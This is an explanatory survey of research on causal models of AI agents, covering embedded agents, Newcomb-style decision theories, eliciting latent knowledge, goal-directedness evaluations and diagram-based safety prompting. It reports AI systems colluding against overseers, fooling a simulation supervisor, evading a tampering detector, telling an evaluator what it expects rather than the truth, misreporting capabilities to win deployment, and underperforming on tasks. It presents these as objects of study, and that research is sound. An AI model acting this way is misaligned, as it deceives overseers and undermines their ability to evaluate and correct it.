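Two copies that initially doubt they are playing a copy can become convinced of it by playing each other repeatedly. If α begins at 0.3 and both players care only about the current round, they defect at first. Suppose half of the policies they consider possible defect in the first round, and a quarter defect in both of the first two rounds against an opponent who does the same. A copy was certain to match the first defection, while an unrelated player had an even chance of doing so, so the probability of a copy rises to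 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. After another matching defection it is about 0.63, and both players cooperate from then on. If α starts low enough, they defect forever.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions become accurate if it gives some weight to the true universe among its hypotheses. In repeated games, such agents end up close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs and what happens does not contradict those beliefs. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can still be wrong. For example, once the two copies always cooperate, neither ever tests its belief that the other would match a defection.

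An agent is part of the true universe, so its hypotheses must include worlds in which agents predict the same way it does. AIXI fails this requirement. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor can meet it if programs can consult an oracle, which answers questions such as whether the predictor gives the next bit a probability above p. The predictor is an average over programs that consult the oracle, and the oracle answers questions about the predictor, so the difficult step was proving that a consistent pair exists. The proof does not require the oracle to be computable.

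Being embedded is not enough to make these agents cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent whose beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about its environment behaves just like a dualistic agent. They also treat actions as evidence rather than as interventions, partly because this makes cooperation possible and partly because today's large predictive models work similarly.

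### An automaton in a larger computer

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) focus more on the agent's size in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment can run any algorithm, and all its cells follow the same update rule, which depends only on the cell and a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life is one such environment. An embedded automaton consists of three finite groups of cells, for inputs, outputs and internal state. One function of the inputs and internal state gives the output, and another gives the next internal state.

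They prove that under one condition this automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent in a partly observable environment. Apart from the internal state, the cells that determine the next internal state must be exactly the input cells. A decision diagram with an information link from the inputs would then be appropriate. The condition seems easy to break in a physical machine. It fails if a glider can hit the internal cells from the side, or if a technician can open the case and change the memory.

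The automaton's finite internal state also limits its behaviour. It has three internal cells that can each be on or off, which gives it eight internal states, so if its input never changes, its behaviour must start repeating within eight steps. The environment, however, can produce sequences that never repeat. Adding cells raises the limit but can't remove it, because an agent is always smaller than the world that contains it.

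Lewandowski and colleagues propose that such agents should maximise interactivity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest one that does so when given its past behaviour. Interactivity is high when behaviour is complex but predictable from experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that an agent which stops learning achieves less of it than it could. The second result may not hold for other goals, such as lifting identical boxes, where a robot may lose nothing when it stops learning.

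Interactivity is generally impossible to compute, so the experiment used prediction errors to approximate it. Each agent observed only its own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, which increased with the number of layers, but standard nonlinear networks did not sustain theirs. The networks had at most four layers, and unstable training may explain part of the difference.

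### Newcomb's problem

When an agent is part of the world, other people can also predict what it will do. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

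Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. An agent that learns it has taken one box should be 99% sure that the box contains the million.

| Choice | If the million is there | If it isn't | Expected value given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |

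One-boxing is better by this calculation even if the predictor is right only 50.1% of the time.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and the choice cannot change what is already in the box. If the million is there with probability p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p.

Defenders of one-boxing reply that evidential agents nearly always leave as millionaires and causal agents almost never do. A causal agent can answer that the predictor rewards a disposition, and that the contents of the box are already fixed when the agent chooses.

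### Choosing an action or a decision rule

An ordinary causal influence diagram leaves out the connection between the agent's choice and the prediction, since neither causes the other. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents this connection with mechanism nodes, each of which stands for the rule that sets a variable. The agent's decision rule influences both its decision and the predictor's rule, which in turn influences the prediction. The decision and the prediction both influence the payoff.

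Evidential and causal decision theory both evaluate the action. An evidential agent conditions on its decision, which is evidence about its decision rule and therefore about the prediction. A causal agent intervenes on its decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. Functional decision theory, a newer proposal, evaluates the decision rule instead. Intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction, so a functional agent takes one box.

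A variant with two transparent boxes separates functional from evidential agents. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw that it was full. An agent that can see the million learns nothing more about the boxes from its own choice, so evidential and causal agents both take the extra $1,000. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so these agents average $11,000. The rule "take one box if it is full, and otherwise take the $1,000" averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent prefers this rule only if it evaluates rules without first updating on what it sees. MacDermott and colleagues call such an agent updateless.

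Functional decision theory also uses logical rather than physical causation, which matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Changing one copy's decision rule has no physical effect on the other's, but both rules are outputs of the same source code, so if that code produced a different rule, both copies would change. Combining these two distinctions gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
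|---|---|---|---|
| evidential | one box | both | cooperate |
| causal | both | both | defect |
| functional, but updating on observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

Agents following these theories also need different evidence. An evidential agent can learn from watching similar agents. A causal agent needs an experiment that assigns actions at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. An updateless causal agent needs one that assigns decision rules instead of actions. Nobody knows, even in principle, how a functional agent could discover what would follow if its source code gave a different output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that the updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for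 the functional one, since the two seem to disagree only about problems that may not be well defined.

Mechanism nodes also help make such problems well defined. Suppose the predictor in the transparent-box problem tried to predict the action itself. An agent that takes one box only when the million is missing would prove every prediction wrong, and the graph would contain a cycle from decision to prediction and back. The cycle disappears if the prediction depends on the decision rule instead.

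According to MacDermott and colleagues, earlier work on incentives assumed causal decision theory, and agents that follow other theories will face different incentives. In Newcomb's problem, no directed path runs from the decision to the prediction, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive on the prediction. But a path runs from the decision rule through the prediction to the payoff. A supervisor who tests an agent in simulation before letting it act is a predictor of this kind. Evolution strategies, which select whole policies, learned to fool such a supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's experiment.

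Some proposals for AI systems to police one another face a related problem. They rely on each system having a reason to expose the others, just as each player in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to defect. MacDermott and colleagues warn that systems that reason like the cooperating twins might instead collude against their overseers.

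## A question-answering system whose evaluator cannot see the truth

People want to ask AI systems about things that people cannot check themselves, such as whether a long program contains a hidden fault. If the answer is wrong, the system may be mistaken, or it may have given an answer that differs from what it believes. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs two causal influence diagrams, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the system believes it to be.

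*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* illustrates the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. In the true diagram, an arrow runs from the player's position to the linesmen's signal. A referee who thinks the linesmen have taken bribes has a diagram without that arrow. If the linesmen are in fact always right, this referee may disallow a good goal while sincerely believing that the player was offside. Someone who had only the true diagram would predict that a referee who wants to be right follows the signal.

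### What an adaptable agent must have learned

The incentive tests in earlier sections use one diagram, which assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that stays close to optimal under a wide enough range of changes to its environment has approximately correct beliefs.

Regret measures the agent's performance as the gap in expected utility between its policy and the best one. The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, for example by fixing or reversing it, and mixtures, which apply different interventions with chosen probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no further training. If its regret is zero for every mixture, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the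 utility. If its regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph.

The umbrella problem shows how someone could extract this knowledge. Suppose an experimenter knows the person's utilities but not the climate, and there is no forecast. Taking the umbrella is worth 6 and leaving it is worth 10 on a dry day, so the person leaves it whenever the chance of rain is below 0.4. The experimenter announces that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The person switches to taking the umbrella when q reaches 1/7. If the natural chance of rain is p, then q + (1 − q)p = 0.4 at the switch, so p = 0.3.

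Interventions also reveal the direction of the arrows. A person who knows that a prankster has set the forecast to "rain" should ignore it and leave the umbrella at home, but someone who thought that forecasts caused rain would take an umbrella.

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the general argument as an induction. An agent that keeps its utility high despite disturbances must know how that utility depends on its direct causes, then how those causes depend on their own causes, and so on upstream.

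The theorem requires that the decision not affect the utility through the environment, which is true of deciding whether to carry an umbrella but not of recommending content. It also requires that some change to the environment alter the best policy. Even then, it holds for almost all models but not every one, because a variable might affect how much the utility varies without affecting its average, in which case no optimal choice would depend on that variable.

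The most demanding condition is the range of changes the agent must cope with, which includes every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, even those it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete model.

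*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. It also identifies conditions under which one adaptable agent is enough to recover the full model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. A shorter version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an algorithm that requires optimal policies, a known utility function and some knowledge of the graph around the decision. The algorithm does not recover the probabilities of variables that the decision directly affects, such as a gripper's response to a command.

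### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent sees the whole state of a finite environment whose rules do not change and in which it can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of up to n steps in sequence, and achieves each with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. They prove that its policy determines every transition probability P, the chance that an action in one state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

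√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses goals that the agent can choose to achieve in either of two ways. For example, a robot could say "few" or "many" and then command its gripper to close 100 times. If it says "few", it succeeds if the gripper closes at most k times, and if it says "many", it succeeds if the gripper closes more than k times. If the gripper closes 90% of the time, a competent robot says "many" when k is small and switches to "few" when k is around 90, so the switching point reveals the probability.

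With P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals of 1,001 steps has a similar bound, 0.042. In tests on a random environment with 20 states, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that it can be optimal even though its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Pursuing many goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. An agent can plan without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it may need to know once someone interferes with one of them.

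The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment, but it doesn't show that the agent plans with that model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. Richens and colleagues also describe a version for agents that are competent when judged by their own beliefs, which may be wrong. For these agents, the same algorithm recovers the model of the world that the agent believes.

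### Different beliefs behind the same behaviour

These theorems use an agent's behaviour in many environments or towards many goals. An observer with data from one environment can infer much less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent maximises expected utility under its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in training.

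In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In training, 40% of patients have normal blood pressure. Among these patients, A helps half and B helps everyone. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives them all normal blood pressure. The table shows the recovery rates under two causal models that fit the training data equally well.

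| Treatment | In training, both models | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI will choose B if it has learned model 1 and A if it has learned model 2, and no amount of data from the original patients would show which one it has learned. The models can differ because an unobserved factor, such as general fitness, may affect both blood pressure and recovery. Patients whose blood pressure is naturally normal may therefore respond differently from patients who need the drug.

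Bellot and colleagues derive exact limits on what an observer can rule out. In the worst case for B, B helps none of the 60% whose blood pressure the drug changes, while A helps all of them. B's recovery rate is 0.4 and A's is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, as in model 2. If more than two thirds of the training patients had normal blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, B would be better even in the worst case, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

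If the AI knows that some part of its environment has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule anything out. The observer also cannot tell from behaviour in training that an AI believes its decisions are unfair in the counterfactual sense, because any behaviour is consistent with a model in which they are fair. All these limits assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. If the AI pursues a proxy for the measured utility, the observer needs to know how closely the two are related, and even then can rule out less.

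### Truth and honesty in a weather reporter

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to honestly report what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states this problem using causal influence diagrams. In its main example, a system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather.

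A variable is observable to a decision-maker who has direct access to it when deciding, and latent otherwise. The reports list temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which are observable to both the system and its developers. Sunshine affects these measurements but does not appear in the reports, so it is latent for both. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the system's utility because the developers cannot base a reward on something they do not observe.

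A system may infer more than its developers can from the same data. For example, the operator of a drone may receive its laser measurements but be unable to interpret them, while the drone can use them to work out the shapes of nearby objects.

An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's true value. It is honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. If the system observes o, the answer y to a question about Y is honest when

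Pr<sub>A</sub>(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(Y = y′ | o)

for every alternative y′, where Pr<sub>A</sub> comes from the system's own diagram. Suppose that 90% of warm, dry days are sunny and the system knows this. "Sunny" is then its honest answer on every such day, but it is truthful on only 90% of them. If the system wrongly believed that most warm, dry days were cloudy, its honest answer would be "cloudy". The definition sets a low bar in one respect, since a system that is 51% sure can give its answer without expressing any doubt.

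The paper uses Richens and Everitt's theorem to give conditions under which the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. If the system's observations determine the answer with certainty, and its regret is small enough under all the changes the theorem requires, its best guess is always true.

Even when honest answers and true answers differ, rewarding true answers encourages honesty, because a system trying to maximize this reward should give its best guess. But developers can reward only the answers they judge to be true.

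### A code checker with two possible goals

Suppose developers train a system to say whether programs are correct, and reward it for agreeing with an engineer who has checked them. The engineer finds obvious faults but misses subtle ones. Two policies are possible:

| Program | Reporting correctness | Predicting the engineer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| no fault | "correct" | "correct" |
| obvious fault | "faulty" | "faulty" |
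| subtle fault | "faulty" | "correct" |

If no program in the training data has a subtle fault, the policies give the same answers as each other during training and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only when someone later asks about a program with a subtle fault.

A system that learns to predict the verdict is an example of goal misgeneralisation. It performs well in training, but in new situations it competently pursues a goal the developers did not intend. This differs from losing the ability to find faults, since the system may recognise the subtle fault and still say "correct" because the engineer would. The same answer would be honest if the system had failed to notice the fault.

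One of the paper's two theorems about such systems covers training in which the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, meaning that the best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from the best guess about the truth. Under this condition, every optimal system predicts the verdict instead of answering honestly. Suppose 10% of the training programs have subtle faults that the system can recognise but the engineer always misses. A system that reports whether each program is actually correct gets an average reward of 0.9, while one that predicts the engineer's verdict gets 1.

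Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer mislabels an unpredictable 10% of programs, honest reporting still earns 0.9, and no policy can do better. Missing a minority of subtle faults also does no harm. If the engineer misses 40% of them, "faulty" is still the best guess about both the program and the verdict.

The other theorem covers training in which the evaluator makes no mistakes. Training may still produce the system that predicts verdicts if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training process does not favor any agent over an equally capable one. The proof uses an agent whose goal in every situation is to match the evaluator's verdicts. This agent is optimal throughout training, so the feedback does not rule it out.

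### The premise about training

The second theorem depends mainly on the premise of indifference. The paper defines this to mean that, as far as the developers know, training could produce any agent that is optimal on the training data. If one of those agents is dishonest, it follows almost immediately that the developers have no guarantee of honesty. The theorem does not show that dishonesty is likely.

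The premise would no longer hold if developers knew how training selects between policies. For example, if training reliably found the simpler policy, and reporting correctness were simpler than modelling an engineer, developers could expect the honest system. But the engineer's habits might be simpler to learn than all the ways code can fail, and training would then favour the dishonest system.

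Feedback from the system's internals could also help. The paper limits its claim to feedback that depends only on behaviour, and suggests interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, as future work. The two code checkers give identical answers in training but may compute them differently. A tool that could read whether a network represented a program as faulty might tell them apart before their answers differed. The tool would have to work on subtle faults, where developers have few ways to check its readings. Training against those readings might also teach the system to hide what it represents, much as an agent in the REALab simulator learned to evade a tampering detector.

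Developers can also make the training data less ambiguous. If they insert subtle faults into working programs, they know the right answers without having to look for the faults. Reporting whether a program is correct then earns more reward than predicting what the engineer would have said unaided. But the theorem applies again if the people who label the data would be wrong in other situations, and a system might learn to report whatever those people know.

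The paper also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If a question refers to something with no counterpart in the system's model, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. The paper leaves this problem open and does not propose a training method.

### Dishonesty and deception

A system can give a dishonest answer without trying to deceive. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined belief, intention and deception for causal games. According to *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), these definitions refer only to behaviour. They can therefore be applied to systems whose internals nobody can interpret. But Bellot and colleagues' results suggest that attributing beliefs this way requires observing a system in several environments.

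Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy over some alternative. The test is whether the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative if the outcome were guaranteed. For example, in a game where a player is either strong or weak, the player can defend or retreat, and an opponent then decides whether to attack. The player is rarely weak, so its best policy is always to defend, which makes it look strong. The opponent's best policy is to attack only if the player retreats. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the player would choose the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. So when the player defends while weak, it intends to prevent the attack.

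By this test, the code checker that predicts verdicts need not intend to change anyone's beliefs. During training, the engineer reaches a verdict by reading the program, and the checker's answer does not affect that verdict. If the engineer saw the answer first, the diagram would have a path from the answer through the verdict to the reward, and the checker could then have an incentive to persuade the engineer.

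### When the evaluator and the system disagree about the test

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world. It suggests that a fuller treatment could use the framework in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025). This framework extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to agents that believe in different diagrams and have beliefs about each other's beliefs.

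In their example, a person tests an AI that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The AI reports its level, and the person decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The person can see the true level and is testing honesty, so to the person, deploying an honest AI is worth 1, deploying a dishonest one is worth −5 and not deploying is worth 0. But the AI believes that the person sees only its report and is testing for dangerous capabilities. In the AI's diagram, deploying a low-capability AI is worth 1 to the person and deploying a high-capability one is worth −5.

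The AI therefore always reports low capabilities. In its diagram, a person who sees this report expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deployment and goes ahead, so the AI expects to get 1. In reality, the person catches the AI whenever its capabilities are high, so it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, less than the 1 it would have got by telling the truth. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either diagram, so an analyst who used only one of them would not predict it.

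Game theorists usually assume that players' beliefs come from a common prior, a shared set of starting probabilities that each player updates on private information. No common prior fits this example, because the AI is certain that the true diagram is false. The prior would have to give that diagram zero probability, and the person could then never come to believe it.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium still exists if the game is finite and the agents remember everything they have seen and done. However, the equilibrium can include strange expectations. The person is certain the AI's diagram is wrong, so the equilibrium doesn't restrict what the person would do if that diagram were right. The AI may therefore expect the person to decide at random, even though it believes the person is rational and shares its diagram.

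To avoid this, Foxabbott and colleagues limit how many layers of beliefs about beliefs the agents have. The analyst fixes the policies of the other agents at the deepest layer, finds the best response to them, and works back up. For example, the AI might imagine a person who assumes that every AI reports low capabilities. That imagined person would deploy the AI, so the AI reports low capabilities. The real person can predict this report and refuses to deploy the AI when its capabilities are high.

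## Language-model agents: measuring goals and reasoning with diagrams

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or tapping on a phone screen, and receives the results. Most tasks people give it have no reward function. An analyst drawing its causal influence diagram may therefore not know what the utility node should contain, or whether the agent pursues any goal consistently enough to need one. Researchers have used causal models to define what it means for such a system to have a goal or an intention, and have also given agents the diagrams to help them reason.

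### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's decisions from a goal than by guessing at random.

The analyst starts with a candidate utility function. For each expected utility that some policy could reach, the analyst finds the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. These policies predict how agents with that goal would behave at every level of competence. The score comes from whichever of them best predicts the system's actual policy π:

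MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[Σ<sub>D</sub> (log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n<sub>D</sub>))],

where π′ ranges over the predicting policies and n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options at decision D. For a single decision, each predicting policy chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), and a higher β means a more competent agent.

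Suppose a mouse smells whether some cheese is to its left or right, with equal chances, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best predictor has β = ln 2, which makes going towards the cheese four times as likely as going away. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. It would be 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, if the mouse always went towards the cheese, and 0 if it moved at random.

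A mouse that went away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because consistently avoiding it is as unlikely to happen by chance as consistently going towards it. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

If the utility function is unknown, the analyst takes the highest score over a set of candidates, such as every utility function of some chosen variables. The cheese example has only three cases: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring. The highest score is again 0.19.

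The mouse would score 0 on its final position alone, because it goes left as often as right and so no preference for one side predicts its choices. Yet the mouse can have an instrumental control incentive on its position, because that is how it gets the cheese. A variable that an agent controls as a means to an end can therefore score 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that intermediate variables score at least as high as the end if they d-separate the decisions from it. The mouse's position and the cheese's location meet this condition, so the mouse's score on the pair must be at least 0.19, its score for getting the cheese.

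One test of the measure used a small gridworld with a cliff. An optimal agent scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but 18.9 when it was four squares, because more policies reach a larger goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When the algorithm had to find the utility function itself, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real one.

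The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any policy that never randomises gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. A low score may mean only that the analyst chose the wrong variables. Unlike the causal definition of an agent, the measure requires no mechanism nodes and gives a degree instead of a yes or no. But it describes behaviour only in the conditions the analyst observed, and computing it requires running other policies in the same environment.

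### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that scores 0.19 may care little about cheese or have a poor sense of smell. Two evaluations of language models are designed to separate these explanations, though neither uses a causal influence diagram.

The more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, had to walk to a goal square in a grid that it could see in full. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The model succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door, but it also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs without a door, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

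They then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The reconstructed maps had about 70% of squares correct. On average, 57.9% of the model's suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model often pursued the goal competently but was wrong about where things were.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The model has only four possible moves, and often two of them are optimal, so many wrong moves will be optimal on a wrong map by chance. In the most maze-like grids, the figure was only 37.4%. Changing the activations at a single layer also did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses the map that the network reads.

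Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead estimate how well a model could do if it used all its abilities. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

If random choices build a tower 15 cm high on average and a model using its full ability would build one 18 cm high, then a model that actually builds a 17 cm tower scores 2/3. A model with little ability can still score 1 by doing its best.

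They estimate a model's full ability by splitting each task into subtasks. In one task, the model is given three to five blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings have a random error of about 10%. In a separate subtask, the model only has to estimate one block's height. A simulation then adds the errors from this subtask to the true heights, picks the two blocks that appear tallest and records the height of the resulting tower.

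A second task is to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Its subtasks are listing the possible arrangements, working out their heights and choosing the best one. A third task adds building the towers while random actions and Wikipedia excerpts interfere, and a fourth combines everything.

The tests took place in March and April 2025 and covered eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but both appeared to score slightly below 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

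Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, output that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building towers on request, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

Everitt and colleagues tested whether long conversations explained why the Gemini models fell short on the whole task by leading them through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it remained well below its estimated ability.

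Calling the shortfall a lack of effort assumes that the models knew how to combine the subtasks, and the transcripts mostly support that assumption. The label also ignores any goals the models acquired in training. A model that learned to finish quickly may be pursuing that goal very well when it measures each block only once. All eight models are now old, and the tests left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

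### What an agent intends

A system can cause an outcome that is not its goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* identifies which outcomes are goals by checking whether the agent would be willing to switch policies if the outcome were guaranteed, the same test already used for deception. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

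The formal definition uses a structural causal influence model of the world as the agent believes it to be. An agent with policy π intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set of outcomes Y for which some alternative policy π′ satisfies

E<sub>π</sub>[U] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[U<sub>Y<sub>π</sub>|W</sub>].

The right-hand side is the expected utility of π′ when the variables in Y keep the values that π would have given them, but only in the settings W. A setting is one complete assignment of the noise terms. Y can contain several outcomes because an agent may have several reasons, none of which is sufficient alone.

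Both Y and W must be as small as possible, which keeps side effects out of Y and lucky accidents out of W. For example, if a user falls asleep with a video app running, the recommender gets viewing time but did not intend to get it that way, because any recommendation would have had the same result.

An instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies gain or lose from the decision's effect on a variable. Intention concerns particular outcomes and why the agent chose its actual policy, which may not be optimal. An agent can have the incentive without the intention. For example, the version of the content recommender that showed plain posts had an instrumental control incentive on opinion, but it did not intend to keep users moderate, because it would have chosen plain posts even if users were certain to stay moderate.

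Both concepts have the same graph test, the path test, which is sound and complete for intention too.

Nobody can directly observe a language model's beliefs and utilities, so the paper adds a behavioural definition of intention, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. This definition agrees with the original one for an agent that adapts optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

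The paper applies the behavioural version to GPT-4 by adding a sentence to the prompt. A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The paper takes this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help. In another test, GPT-4 had to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying if the user had already said it, but not if the user had said "apple".

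In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The paper suggests two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach the user. Or it may have recognised them from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the explosive.

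This ambiguity probably affects most tests of this kind. An intervention in a diagram fixes one variable and leaves the agent's goals unchanged, whereas a sentence in a prompt can change the model's beliefs, its goals and its assumptions about what the user wants.

### Giving the diagram to the agent

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the diagrams to change an agent's behaviour instead of analysing it. Before starting a task, a language model builds a causal influence diagram from the user's instruction and a list of possible actions, calling functions that add nodes and arrows. It labels each utility node as a helpfulness or safety node. A program based on PyCID checks the diagram for cycles and disconnected parts.

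The agent then receives the diagram as a text list of nodes and arrows. Before each action, it must identify the node that matches its current stage, consider what would be most helpful, describe the harmful consequences in the diagram and judge whether following the instruction is safe. After each action, the model may revise the diagram using what the agent has just seen.

In one task, a user asks the agent to share the latest text message, which contains a verification code. With an ordinary safety prompt, GPT-4o noted that it should not share sensitive information but then shared the message. When given a diagram with a node for privacy violation, it asked for the user's consent.

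Hahm and colleagues used three benchmarks. MobileSafetyBench has tasks on an emulated Android phone, including 35 risky ones for the main test. RedCode-Exec has 4,050 cases of dangerous code, and AgentHarm has 176 harmful requests. The table shows how often GPT-4o refused. The safety prompts, which came from earlier work, also told the agent to look for risks.

| Benchmark | Safety prompt | Diagram, never revised | Diagram, revised |
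|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench | about 26% | 37.1% | 80.0% |
| RedCode-Exec | 30.8% | 46.4% | 46.9% |
| AgentHarm | about 74% | 85.2% | 86.9% |

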